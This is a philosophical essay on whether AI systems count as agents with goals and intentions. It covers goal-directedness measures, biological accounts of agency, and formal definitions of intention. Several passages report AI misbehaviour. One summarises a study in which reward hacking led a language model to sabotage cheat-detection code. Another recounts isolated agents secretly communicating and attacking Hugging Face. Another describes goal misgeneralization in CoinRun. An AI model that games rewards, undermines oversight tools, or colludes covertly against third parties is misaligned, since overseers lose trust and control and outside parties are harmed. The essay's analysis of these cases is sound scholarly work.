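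"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on its chosen side 75% of the time and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3, so a mouse that has learned this goes right.

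The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left instead of the right nine times in ten. After enough trials to learn this, the mouse starts going left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed on the right but the ice usually carried the mouse in the direction opposite to the one it chose. The mouse's choice therefore depends on the choice's consequences.

Two more interventions identify the goal and the decision. First, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's final position. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Second, the experimenter disconnects the mouse's choice from everything that follows. If the mouse then stops adapting, it had been adapting for the sake of the consequences. The mercury in a thermometer, by contrast, would keep responding to temperature even if nothing depended on its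 level.

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions had different effects. A falling stone fails this test because it would fall in exactly the same way if there were a net or a pond underneath. A thermostat fails too. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on in a cold room and make the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts.

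The game player therefore stops being an agent when its training ends. The route planner seems to pass if someone updates its map, since it will then choose a different route if a road has become slower. Butlin's learning requirement gave the opposite result for both machines. The language-model agent, despite its fixed network, may well choose a different flight if the user mentions that the cheap airline now charges for bags. Whether it passes depends on whether telling it about a change is a fair test, as it would be for a person.

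Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents under a set of assumptions, one of which is that agents always choose what is best for them. They also show that the procedure breaks down when a human and a robot assistant share the same goal. It then finds a single agent, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know which of the two did something.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

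The third test gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of sorting systems into two classes. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) as how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular utility, meaning a number attached to each outcome.

The investigator first decides what counts as a choice and which utility to test. For each average utility that the system could achieve, the method then finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies serve as the predictions. They assume nothing about the system except how well it does, and they range from perfect through mediocre to as bad as possible. The score for a single choice among n actions is

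> MEG = the maximum, over these predictions q, of the average of [ln q(action) − ln(1/n)]

The average covers the actions the system actually takes. The second term subtracts what blind guessing would achieve. When the system makes several choices in a row, the method adds up the terms.

MacDermott and colleagues also use a mouse, with cheese to its left or right and no ice. If the mouse goes to the cheese three times out of four, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.75. If q is the probability predicted for the move the mouse actually makes, the average of ln q is 0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25, or −0.56. Blind guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, which is 0.13 lower.

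| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| Four times in five | 0.19 |
| Three times in four | 0.13 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| One time in four | 0.13 |
| Never | 0.69 |

The highest possible score with two actions is ln 2, about 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets this score too, because the measure doesn't depend on whether the system does well or badly by the chosen utility. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They add that anyone who disagrees can make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

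Doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of goal-directedness than doing well at a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the MEG of the best possible policy in a simulated 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, MEG fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies did well. When they instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the policy, MEG stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the one they had specified predicted it better.

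But suppose an investigator treats the falling stone's movement at each moment as a choice between up and down, and takes low height as the utility. The stone always goes down, so it gets the maximum MEG score, 0.69 per choice. The definition allows this because MEG compares the goal with blind guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with a mechanical explanation. The stone surely has no alternatives to choose between, but the investigator has to judge that independently of the calculation.

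### What the results are relative to

In the worked example, the van's score depends on the utility and the available options the investigator assumes, even when its behaviour is the same. Suppose it takes route B every morning, and its rewards for speed are 10 on A, 7 on B and 3 on C. If speed is the utility, even the best prediction gives B a probability of only about 0.336. The score is 0.007 out of a possible 1.10, so the van looks almost as if it were picking routes at random. If the utility also includes a penalty of 2 for every minute near the school, B is the best route and the score is the full 1.10. If the utility is speed alone but a filter has removed A, B is the best remaining route and the score is 0.69, the maximum for two options. An investigator who tests a constrained maximiser against its objective but leaves out the constraint may therefore find almost no goal-directedness.

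MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Any policy that involves no chance is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they say that measuring a language model against the text it produces would not be very insightful. A system may also strongly pursue something that nobody thought to measure. They therefore treat the score as evidence relative to the chosen set of variables, and a low score does not show that the system lacks goals.

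Abel and colleagues generalise the point. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each condition depends on a prior commitment by the observer:

- *Boundary.* A person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For a learning program, one can draw the line around the whole network or only its last few layers, and this can change what its best policy is.
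- *Source of action.* On the causal test, whether a model contains an agent can depend on which variables the modeller includes.
- *Goal.* Since some reward fits any behaviour, one needs a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to pick out the meaningful goals.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it adapts if any change in output counts. But it always gives the same output for the same input, so on a stricter standard it doesn't adapt.

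They call the four commitments together a *reference frame* and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. They argue for this philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. *Agency in Physics* (2020) reached a similar view by a different route, considering a gas compressed by a piston. A person pushing the piston has the same kind of effect on the gas as wind pushing air down a mountainside. On this view, the "agent" is the system whose own physical causes the account leaves out.

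Realists about agency find this unacceptable. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that it makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But Abel and colleagues would accept that consequence, and the objection doesn't show that their argument fails. The paper instead sorts the ways systems process information from their surroundings into three ordered classes, and holds that genuine agency arises only in the highest. This hierarchy also needs someone to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin.

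A better reply is that "relative" need not mean "arbitrary", which is the word Abel and colleagues use for these commitments. Once we fix the variables, it is a fact about the mouse that it would turn left if the cheese moved, whatever anyone finds useful to believe. Some frames also predict better than others, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive power as a possible way to choose between them.

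This reply may not fully satisfy a realist. Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a common type of learning program in which one part, the critic, estimates how good each action is, and another part, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed model of the program contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and they regard both as accurate. What would change under a given intervention does not depend on the observer's interests, but the number of agents depends on how finely the observer describes the system.

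### Measurements on language models

Researchers have begun to apply such measures to language models. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how likely a policy is to result from optimising a randomly chosen reward with how likely it is to be chosen at random itself. For language models they used a rougher substitute. They trained versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems, some with a training signal from a single random token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, and others with a signal from every token. A classifier could tell the two kinds apart from the network's internal activity, even after training on a different set of problems. This shows that the training signal leaves a detectable trace, but it is a further assumption that the trace of a sparse signal amounts to having a goal.

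Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate pursuing a goal from being good at it. They define goal-directedness as

> (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of one's abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It may measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement contains random error, typically about 10 per cent of the block's height. The researchers first test how accurately the model can estimate a single block's height as a separate task, and calculate from this how tall its towers should be. Suppose towers built from random pairs of blocks would average 15 centimetres, the model's measuring ability would allow 17, and its towers actually average 16.5. The model has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random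 pairs, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for 3, 4 and 5 blocks. Most models scored below 1, the score for making full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but results stayed well below what the model's abilities allowed.

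All eight models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The ranking of the models is a more lasting result, because it stayed roughly the same across four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this to suggest that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model, which gives realists some support. But the tasks all involved stacking blocks, and the researchers would want hundreds of tasks in many domains. They also note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing the user's goal half-heartedly or balancing it against another goal.

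The formula is also not designed to separate agents from mechanisms. A working thermostat presumably scores 1, because it uses every ability it has.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a complete text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floor to mazes, and the model attempted ten grids of each kind ten times each. It made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on accidental features of the layout.

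Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third layout, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent when there was no key.

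A goal of reaching the square predicts most of this behaviour but not the detours. The model may have a weak second goal of collecting keys, a habit picked up from texts in which keys are usually worth having, or a mistaken idea of what the key was for. We cannot tell which explanation is right by counting moves. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that if a system's internal picture of the world is inaccurate, its behaviour reveals its goals only within strict limits.

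They therefore also looked inside the network using *probes*, small separate programs trained to recover a piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the model's position and the goal, as well as plans several steps long, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with the map and plans. After the model had reasoned in writing, its internal activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move. These findings are better evidence of a represented goal than any score based on behaviour alone, but they do not show that the represented goal *produces* the moves, since information can be present in a network without affecting the output.

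### What a high score leaves undecided

A score based only on behaviour cannot distinguish between systems that behave identically, so the game player and a typed-in table of its moves would have the same MEG. The causal test goes further because it covers what would happen under other conditions, but it does not distinguish between ways of adapting either, so a planner that recalculates and a person who reconsiders both pass.

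None of the tests measures where a goal came from either. If the van's owner replaces speed with fuel economy, the planner will immediately choose routes that save fuel, and it will score as highly for the new objective as it did for the old one. Neither score shows whether the goal was the planner's own or only the owner's.

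## Whether a goal set by others can be the machine's own

The van's owner can replace the planner's objective in a few seconds, so it is tempting to say that the planner never had a goal of its own. Many people go further and conclude that such a machine is not an agent at all. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO* carries a popular version of this view from the head of Microsoft's AI division, who wrote that AI agents have no underlying motivations and only accomplish goals that humans set. As an argument it runs like this:

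1. An agent must have goals of its own.
2. Every goal that a machine pursues, including any sub-goal it forms along the way, is a goal only because of what people want from the machine.
3. So a machine has no goals of its own, and is not an agent.

Popa gives the fullest defence of premise 2 in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Her example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It picks up warning signs that no programmer listed, and it may overestimate the risk of self-harm when the information is ambiguous. This caution makes sense only if the program's purpose is to get people to seek help, and the designers chose that purpose. Popa accepts that some machines may set goals for themselves, but she treats these as sub-goals that serve the goals their designers gave them. The language-model agent, for example, might look for a discount code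 to get the Lisbon flight under 400 euros. Nobody asked it to find a code, but finding one matters only because somebody wants to go to Lisbon cheaply.

Popa ascribes a minimal kind of agency to machines and insists only that any account of it must mention the people whose goals they serve. So one can accept premise 2 and still reject the conclusion that machines aren't agents, if one also rejects premise 1 or reads "of its own" more loosely.

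A human courier gives us reason to doubt the argument. Every turn she takes serves her employer's aims, yet nobody doubts that she is acting. A defender of the argument will reply that she took the job to pay her rent, so her chain of goals leads back to something she wants for herself, whereas the planner's chain leads back to its owner. The reply is fair, but it needs an account of what a chain of goals must end in for the goals to be one's own.

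### Basic agency and the bacterium

Many critics of machine agency trace an agent's goals back to staying alive. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, define basic agency as the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment. Their model case is a bacterium, which continually adjusts its movements and internal processes to survive. They adopt Floridi and Sanders' three criteria but put goals at the centre, requiring an agent to pursue objectives it has defined itself. They describe the goal-directedness of today's AI systems as "more apparent than real" because these systems optimise outcomes that someone specified in advance.

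Formosa and colleagues cite Dennett in support, which is odd because his intentional stance does not require a system to define its own objectives. "Pre-programmed" is also imprecise for the game player, whose programmers wrote the reward but not the policy. Still, the contrast with the bacterium is intuitive, and an older paper develops it in detail.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde note in *Defining Agency* (2009) that most definitions of an agent describe a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They derive three conditions from this and hold that an agent must meet all of them.

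*Individuality* means that a system determines its own boundary. If an observer has to determine it, then explaining one agent requires a second, the observer, who requires a third, and so on. A living cell avoids this regress because it produces its own parts and membrane. A robot, by contrast, is one thing only because bolts hold it together and its designer finds the whole useful.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of its exchange with the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues first tried to define this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in nearly the same way once they are in the air. They settled on a weaker idea:

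> dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
> dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
> Δp = H_T(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q

S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions that determine how they affect each other. System and environment play the same role in the first two lines. The third applies only for a limited time T, during which the system changes one of those conditions. The diver's muscles take her off the rock and into free fall, and the cliff does nothing comparable to her. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether something counts as changing a condition or an ordinary variable.

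*Normativity* means that the exchange can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. A cell can fail, because its chemistry keeps going only within certain bounds, and outside them it falls apart. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell whatever anyone thinks about it. Their examples show how a system can miss one condition and meet the others:

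| Case | Individual? | Source of the exchange? | Own norm at work? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

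A bacterium swims up a sugar gradient by changing how its flagella rotate, and the sugar sustains the machinery that rotates them. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside should not serve as a model of agency. This excludes a route planner. They also say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. A self-sustaining network of habits might also be sufficient, which would help explain why people pursue so many goals unrelated to survival.

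### Closure of constraints

The claim that a cell "produces itself" is vague, and Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, try to make it exact. They use "constraint" in a physical sense, which differs from a limit on a planner's choices. A physical constraint on a process is something that meets two conditions over the time the process takes:

1. The process goes differently with it than without it.
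2. The process leaves the relevant features of it unchanged.

A slope is a constraint on the ball that rolls down it. Blood vessels are constraints on the flow of oxygen, which would otherwise spread by diffusion, and an enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. Over longer periods, vessels and enzymes decay, and something has to repair or replace them. One constraint *depends* on another if the second channels the process that makes or maintains the first. Enzymes, for example, depend on ribosomes, which assemble them by following a genetic template without using the template up.

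A set of constraints has *closure* if each member depends directly on another member and also helps to produce or maintain another. The set must not split into two separate closed sets. The cell has closure even though it takes in food and gives off heat. Not every cycle in nature has it. Water goes from sea to cloud to river and back, but the cloud does not channel the making of the river as a ribosome channels the making of an enzyme. The water only changes form, under external conditions such as sunlight and the shape of the ground.

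A ball rolling down a slope does nothing to maintain the slope. Similarly, the planner's chip, map and scoring rule channel its computation, but computing a route doesn't make or repair any of them. The planner's owner also sets the limit of two minutes past the school. Unlike a bacterium, which produces the structures that keep it going, a maximiser receives its constraints, in both senses of the word, from someone else.

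One could object that good routes earn money, which pays for the planner's upkeep. Montévil and Mossio discuss a similar loop in a group of people where some hunt and others cook. They decline to treat the group as a single closed system, because hunting maintains the other members only through further steps. The van's business also involves further steps, such as the customer paying and the owner booking the mechanic.

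### A robot that must recharge itself

A warehouse robot that drives to a charging point when its battery runs low looks more like the bacterium, because it stops working if it doesn't find energy. It arguably also meets the condition of asymmetry, since it changes its own relation to the charger.

A robot that recharges itself doesn't have closure. Driving uses up the charge, so the charge is part of the flow of energy and isn't a constraint. The motors, wheels and charging point are constraints, but recharging doesn't build or repair them. The robot has a cycle, rather like the water cycle. The norm is also hard to locate in the robot. If the rule is to recharge below 20 per cent, an engineer picked that number. A robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a month and work as before once recharged, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down. Living things have to keep doing something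 to go on existing, which Barandiaran and colleagues call their *precariousness*.

If the robot had two arms, each replacing the other's worn parts with spares from a shelf, each arm would channel the process that maintains the other. This seems to meet the definition of closure, with the spares in the role of food. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, use closure to explain how organisms can have purposes, and they consider it highly unlikely outside biology. That may be true of anything as intricate as a cell, but a loop of two arms doesn't look hard to build. Either the definition needs more content, perhaps a minimum share of the system's parts that the loop must include, or this robot would already have a modest purpose of its own.

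Even then, the purpose would be to maintain the robot's arms. Its objective is to move parcels, which contributes nothing to the loop.

### Language models

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to large language models. They concede that language models comfortably qualify as agents on a computational view of the mind, where thinking is drawing inferences from representations of the world. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call ChatGPT a complete cognitive agent without reservation. Barandiaran and Almendros think such views are too generous because they count outputs as actions whether or not the system has any purpose in producing them.

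On their account, a language model is not an individual, because people and machines outside it keep it in existence. It is not even clear what the individual would be, since candidates include the text being processed, the network and the hardware. The model also has no norms of its own, because its training minimises an error that someone else defined and nothing it does puts its existence at risk. It partly meets the requirement of asymmetry, which is that an agent must be a source of what happens. A model by itself responds passively to a prompt, but the memory, planning and tools that turn it into an agent make it more of a source.

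Barandiaran and Almendros call language models *automata*, which carry out operations without human help but can't define their own identity or norms. They don't want to dismiss the models as mere parrots. Training on human text gives the output the structure of purposeful behaviour, and further training keeps it within bounds that people find sensible.

Some of the factual claims behind these negative verdicts fit chatbots better than they fit current agents. Formosa and colleagues describe language models as fundamentally reactive systems that don't adapt to new contexts. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model has no internal state and never notices a mistake unless someone prompts it. But they also describe systems that keep summaries of earlier work and check their own plans, and note that developers now often build this checking into the models. An agent that reads an error message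 from a payment service and tries another card has noticed a failure without a user pointing it out.

Trying another card is also a way of adapting to a new situation, even if the network itself doesn't change while the agent works. A person who can't form lasting memories adapts only for the moment too, and we don't usually deny that such a person acts.

AI agents can do more than react passively. Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026) recounts an incident in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

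These corrections mainly affect the condition of asymmetry. The one about noticing mistakes also weakens part of the argument about norms, because Barandiaran and Almendros treat a model's failure to notice its own errors as a sign that it has no norms of its own. But their objection that a language model doesn't sustain itself and has nothing to lose still stands without their claims about passivity and unnoticed mistakes. In the same interview, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith warns against inferring an inner life from what such systems can do, and a similar caution applies to norms. The agents' persistence doesn't show that anything would have gone badly *for them* if the attack had failed.

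### Evolution, upbringing and design

The most familiar reply to this argument is that humans didn't choose their basic goals either. Evolution gave us hunger and fear, and our parents and teachers supplied much of the rest. If a goal that comes from outside can't be one's own, then people have hardly any goals of their own.

Popa distinguishes organisms from machines by where their goals come from. An organism's goals come from the interaction of nature and nurture, whereas designers set a machine's. This contrast works for evolution, which isn't a designer, but less well for upbringing, since parents often want something very specific for their children. A daughter whose parents raised her to take over the family bakery may want exactly what they planned for her to want. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people formed by oppressive socialisation, who have their values imposed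 on them, to argue that AI systems lack full autonomy. But people raised under oppression still act, so the comparison gives no reason to deny that machines have basic agency.

Suppose biochemists assemble a bacterium to digest oil spills, and it is molecule for molecule identical to one that evolved. Popa considers artificial life that reproduces and holds that the goals of the research project would explain even its offspring. On her view, the designed bacterium serves human goals and the evolved one doesn't. Barandiaran and colleagues would have to count both as agents with norms of their own, because both maintain themselves in the same way and their conditions for agency don't depend on who made the system. The biological account therefore doesn't support premise 2 in the form Popa defends. Critics who appeal to both accounts, as if the bacterium illustrated the point about design, are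 combining arguments that give opposite answers in this case.

Another reply is that a history of learning can give a system goals regardless of what its designer intended, much as Butlin argues it can make a system an agent. *Teleosemantic* theories explain meaning in a similar way. They hold that an internal state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and that it typically gets this function from a history of selection or learning. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of these theories and of several rival ones, though they find the evidence on whether the models have stable dispositions to act inconclusive. If they are right about representation, a model's states can have content without a person to interpret them. A defender of premise 2 can still point out that a person chose the reward used in training,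 so the question becomes whether training ever produces a goal that this person didn't choose.

### Goals that nobody specified

A trained machine can acquire a goal different from the one it was set, at least on a natural reading of the evidence. The standard demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles, and the only reward is for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the program still got past the obstacles skilfully but often ran straight past the coin to the right-hand end. In another game, the reward was for opening chests, and the keys to them were scarce in training. When the researchers supplied plenty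 of keys, the program collected far more than it could use.

In both games, the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same behaviour, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other. The run past the coin is hard to explain as a sub-goal of something the designers wanted. The player may not have had a goal at all, since a habit of moving right would look much the same. But it kept its skill at avoiding obstacles and used it to get to the wrong place, so describing it as having a goal is at least as useful here as when it did what its designers wanted.

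Language models show related effects. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to do harmful things that the training had never rewarded. When asked to help write code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the other harmful behaviour, even though the model still cheated and earned reward for it. The same reward can therefore leave a system with different tendencies. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in 2026, which went out of its way to fetch a useless key, may be a milder example.

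Even if nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, the attack doesn't show that they had a new goal. Nautilus mentions it alongside reports of AI models acting without instructions, but if the agents attacked to do well at a task that people had given them, Popa could call the attack a sub-goal of that task.

So premise 2 is false if it means that people chose every goal a machine pursues. The more cautious claim that every such goal results from a process people set up still holds, but it also holds for the baker's daughter's goals.

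### Origin, service and stakes

"The goal isn't the machine's own" can mean that the goal came from outside, that it serves someone else, or that nothing is at stake for the machine. People who argue this tend to move between these claims, but in ordinary cases one can be true without the others.

| Case | Goal came from outside? | Serves someone else? | Anything at stake for the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
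| Guide dog leading its owner | yes, through training | yes | yes |
| Adult who loves the chess her parents taught her | yes | no | yes |
| Bacterium designed to digest oil | yes | yes | yes |
| CoinRun player heading for the right-hand end | yes, though nobody chose it | no | no |
| Route planner | yes | yes | no |

A goal's outside origin can't disqualify a system from being an agent, because every case in the table has a goal that came from outside. Serving someone else doesn't disqualify it either, since the guide dog does this and is plainly an agent. Only the last column separates the living things from the machines, and the biological account is strongest on that point.

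It is less clear how a stake makes a particular goal one's own. If an agent needs a stake in the task itself, guiding isn't the guide dog's own goal, because the dog loses nothing when its owner ends up at the wrong shop. If a stake in anything is enough, the two-armed robot moves parcels as an agent because its arms repair each other, but the repairs seem irrelevant to the parcels. Barandiaran and Almendros give a better answer: a person's task belongs to a network of interests and plans that ultimately preserve who that person is. The dog's guiding plausibly belongs to a similar network of habits and attachments, unlike the robot's work with parcels.

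A system with nothing at stake may still have goals. The CoinRun player steers round obstacles towards the end of the level whether or not it has anything to lose, and most theorists of minimal agency require little more than that. But the player has no reason to care whether it gets there. A language-model agent that had to pay for its own servers by booking flights would come closer to having such a reason, since failure would shut it down. Even then, somebody could restart a stored copy years later, which nobody can do for a bacterium that has starved to death.

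## Intending an outcome and merely causing it

A machine that pursues a goal also causes many things unrelated to that goal. If a driverless delivery vehicle takes a short cut across a flower bed, it arrives early and crushes the flowers, and it causes both outcomes equally. If a person had been driving, we would probably say she meant to arrive early and the damage was a side effect. To *intend* an outcome is to aim at it, as an end or a means, and not merely to foresee or cause it.

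### Reasons, attitudes and commitments

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question does not apply if the person replies, "I wasn't aware I was doing that." If a man is asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he may answer that he is working a pump, and if asked why he is pumping, that he is filling a house's water tank. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, notes that such answers reverse the order of the man's own reasoning, which goes from the end to the means.

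The American philosopher Donald Davidson explained intention in terms of two mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), his early theory held that a person acts with an intention when she has a *pro-attitude* (a desire or other favourable attitude) towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. The man at the pump wants to earn his wages and believes that pumping will earn them. Davidson did not think that the person must know she is succeeding. The blog post *Setiya on Intentional Action* (2009) describes his example of a teacher who intends to make ten carbon copies but can't tell whether he is pressing hard enough.

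The van's route planner has rough counterparts of both states: a scoring rule that favours speed and an estimate that a certain route is fast. But Davidson came to think that the two states don't fully account for intention, because someone can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, when there is no action yet for them to explain.

Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, made such plans central to his account of intention. He argued that an intention is more than the strongest desire of the moment, because it commits the person who has it. Someone who has decided to visit a friend in Leeds on Saturday does not keep comparing the visit with a concert in London that evening. Her plan rules out the concert, however good it might be, and leaves her to work out which train to catch.

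The route planner's filter did something similar when it removed route A before the planner compared the others. But the traveller adopted her filter herself, and she will drop it if her friend falls ill. The planner's filter would stay in place until somebody edited it, even if the school closed for good. Employees also work under rules that other people wrote, so the difference can't lie only in who wrote the rule. On Bratman's account, the deciding factor is whether the rule belongs to a plan that the agent can fill in, keep consistent and reconsider.

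The language-model agent comes closer to this. After choosing a Thursday flight to Lisbon, it may ignore hotels with no room until Friday, then reconsider them if the flight sells out. The agent created that restriction and can lift it, but it cannot lift the payment service's 400-euro cap.

### The flower bed

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention using the probabilities an agent assigns to different states of affairs and the utility it attaches to each complete outcome. They count an action as intended if the agent had at least one alternative and expected none to yield more utility. If a climber is so shaken by the thought of dropping his companion that he loses his grip, he did not intend to let go, because by then he had no alternative.

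The definition for outcomes compares the chosen action *a* with a *reference set* of alternatives. The agent intends to affect some features of the world, O, if O is part of a set O′ that meets two conditions:

> 1. EU(a) ≤ the highest EU(a′, with O′ fixed as a would leave it), over the alternatives a′
> 2. no smaller part of O′ satisfies condition 1

EU is expected utility. In words, if these results would happen anyway, some other action would serve the agent at least as well. The second condition excludes results that merely accompany the ones that matter.

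Suppose the vehicle can cross the bed and arrive early, which is worth 5 to it, or keep off the bed and arrive later. To test whether it intends an outcome, we imagine that it keeps off the bed but the outcome happens anyway.

| Version of the case | Crosses the bed | Keeps off | Keeps off, early arrival guaranteed | Keeps off, crushed flowers guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers don't count | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
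| Crushed flowers cost 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | −2 |
| Flattened flowers open a gate | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An outcome meets condition 1 if the number in its column is at least as high as the number for crossing. In the first version, early arrival meets it and the crushed flowers do not, since the vehicle would still take the short cut if the flowers were already flat. The two outcomes together would also meet condition 1, but early arrival does so alone, so condition 2 excludes the flowers. They remain a side effect in the second version, where the damage lowers the score but the vehicle still crosses.

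In the third version, tall flowers block the sensor that opens a gate on the quick route to the customer. The vehicle flattens the flowers, the gate opens and the vehicle arrives early. If something else had flattened them, the vehicle could have stayed off the flower bed and still driven through the gate. The damage is now a means of arriving early, so the vehicle intends it, even though its score gives no value to flattened flowers.

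A designer who wants to protect the flowers can raise the penalty to 6. Crossing now scores −1, so the vehicle keeps off. If the flowers were certain to survive, crossing would score 5 and the vehicle would cross, so by the definition it intends to spare them. If the designer instead uses a filter that bars the vehicle from that patch of ground, the flowers are just as safe, but the vehicle does not intend to spare them, because crossing is not among its options and guaranteeing their survival would change nothing.

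A careful driver may also refuse to consider routes through flower beds, without weighing anything, and we would still say she intends to spare the flowers. On Bratman's account, this is because she adopted the rule for the flowers' sake. The filtered vehicle follows a rule that its designer adopted for that reason.

### What the definitions depend on

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge how much the verdict depends on the model. In a well-known moral puzzle, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person intends the death. Similarly, the gate needs the flowers to be flat, not dead, so a model that separates the two makes their death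 a side effect again. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable when the agent can't imagine one thing without the other.

What someone intends also depends on the reference set, the alternatives we compare the choice with. In their example, a man chooses between two jobs that each pay 1,000 dollars. One would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents, and he takes the first. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

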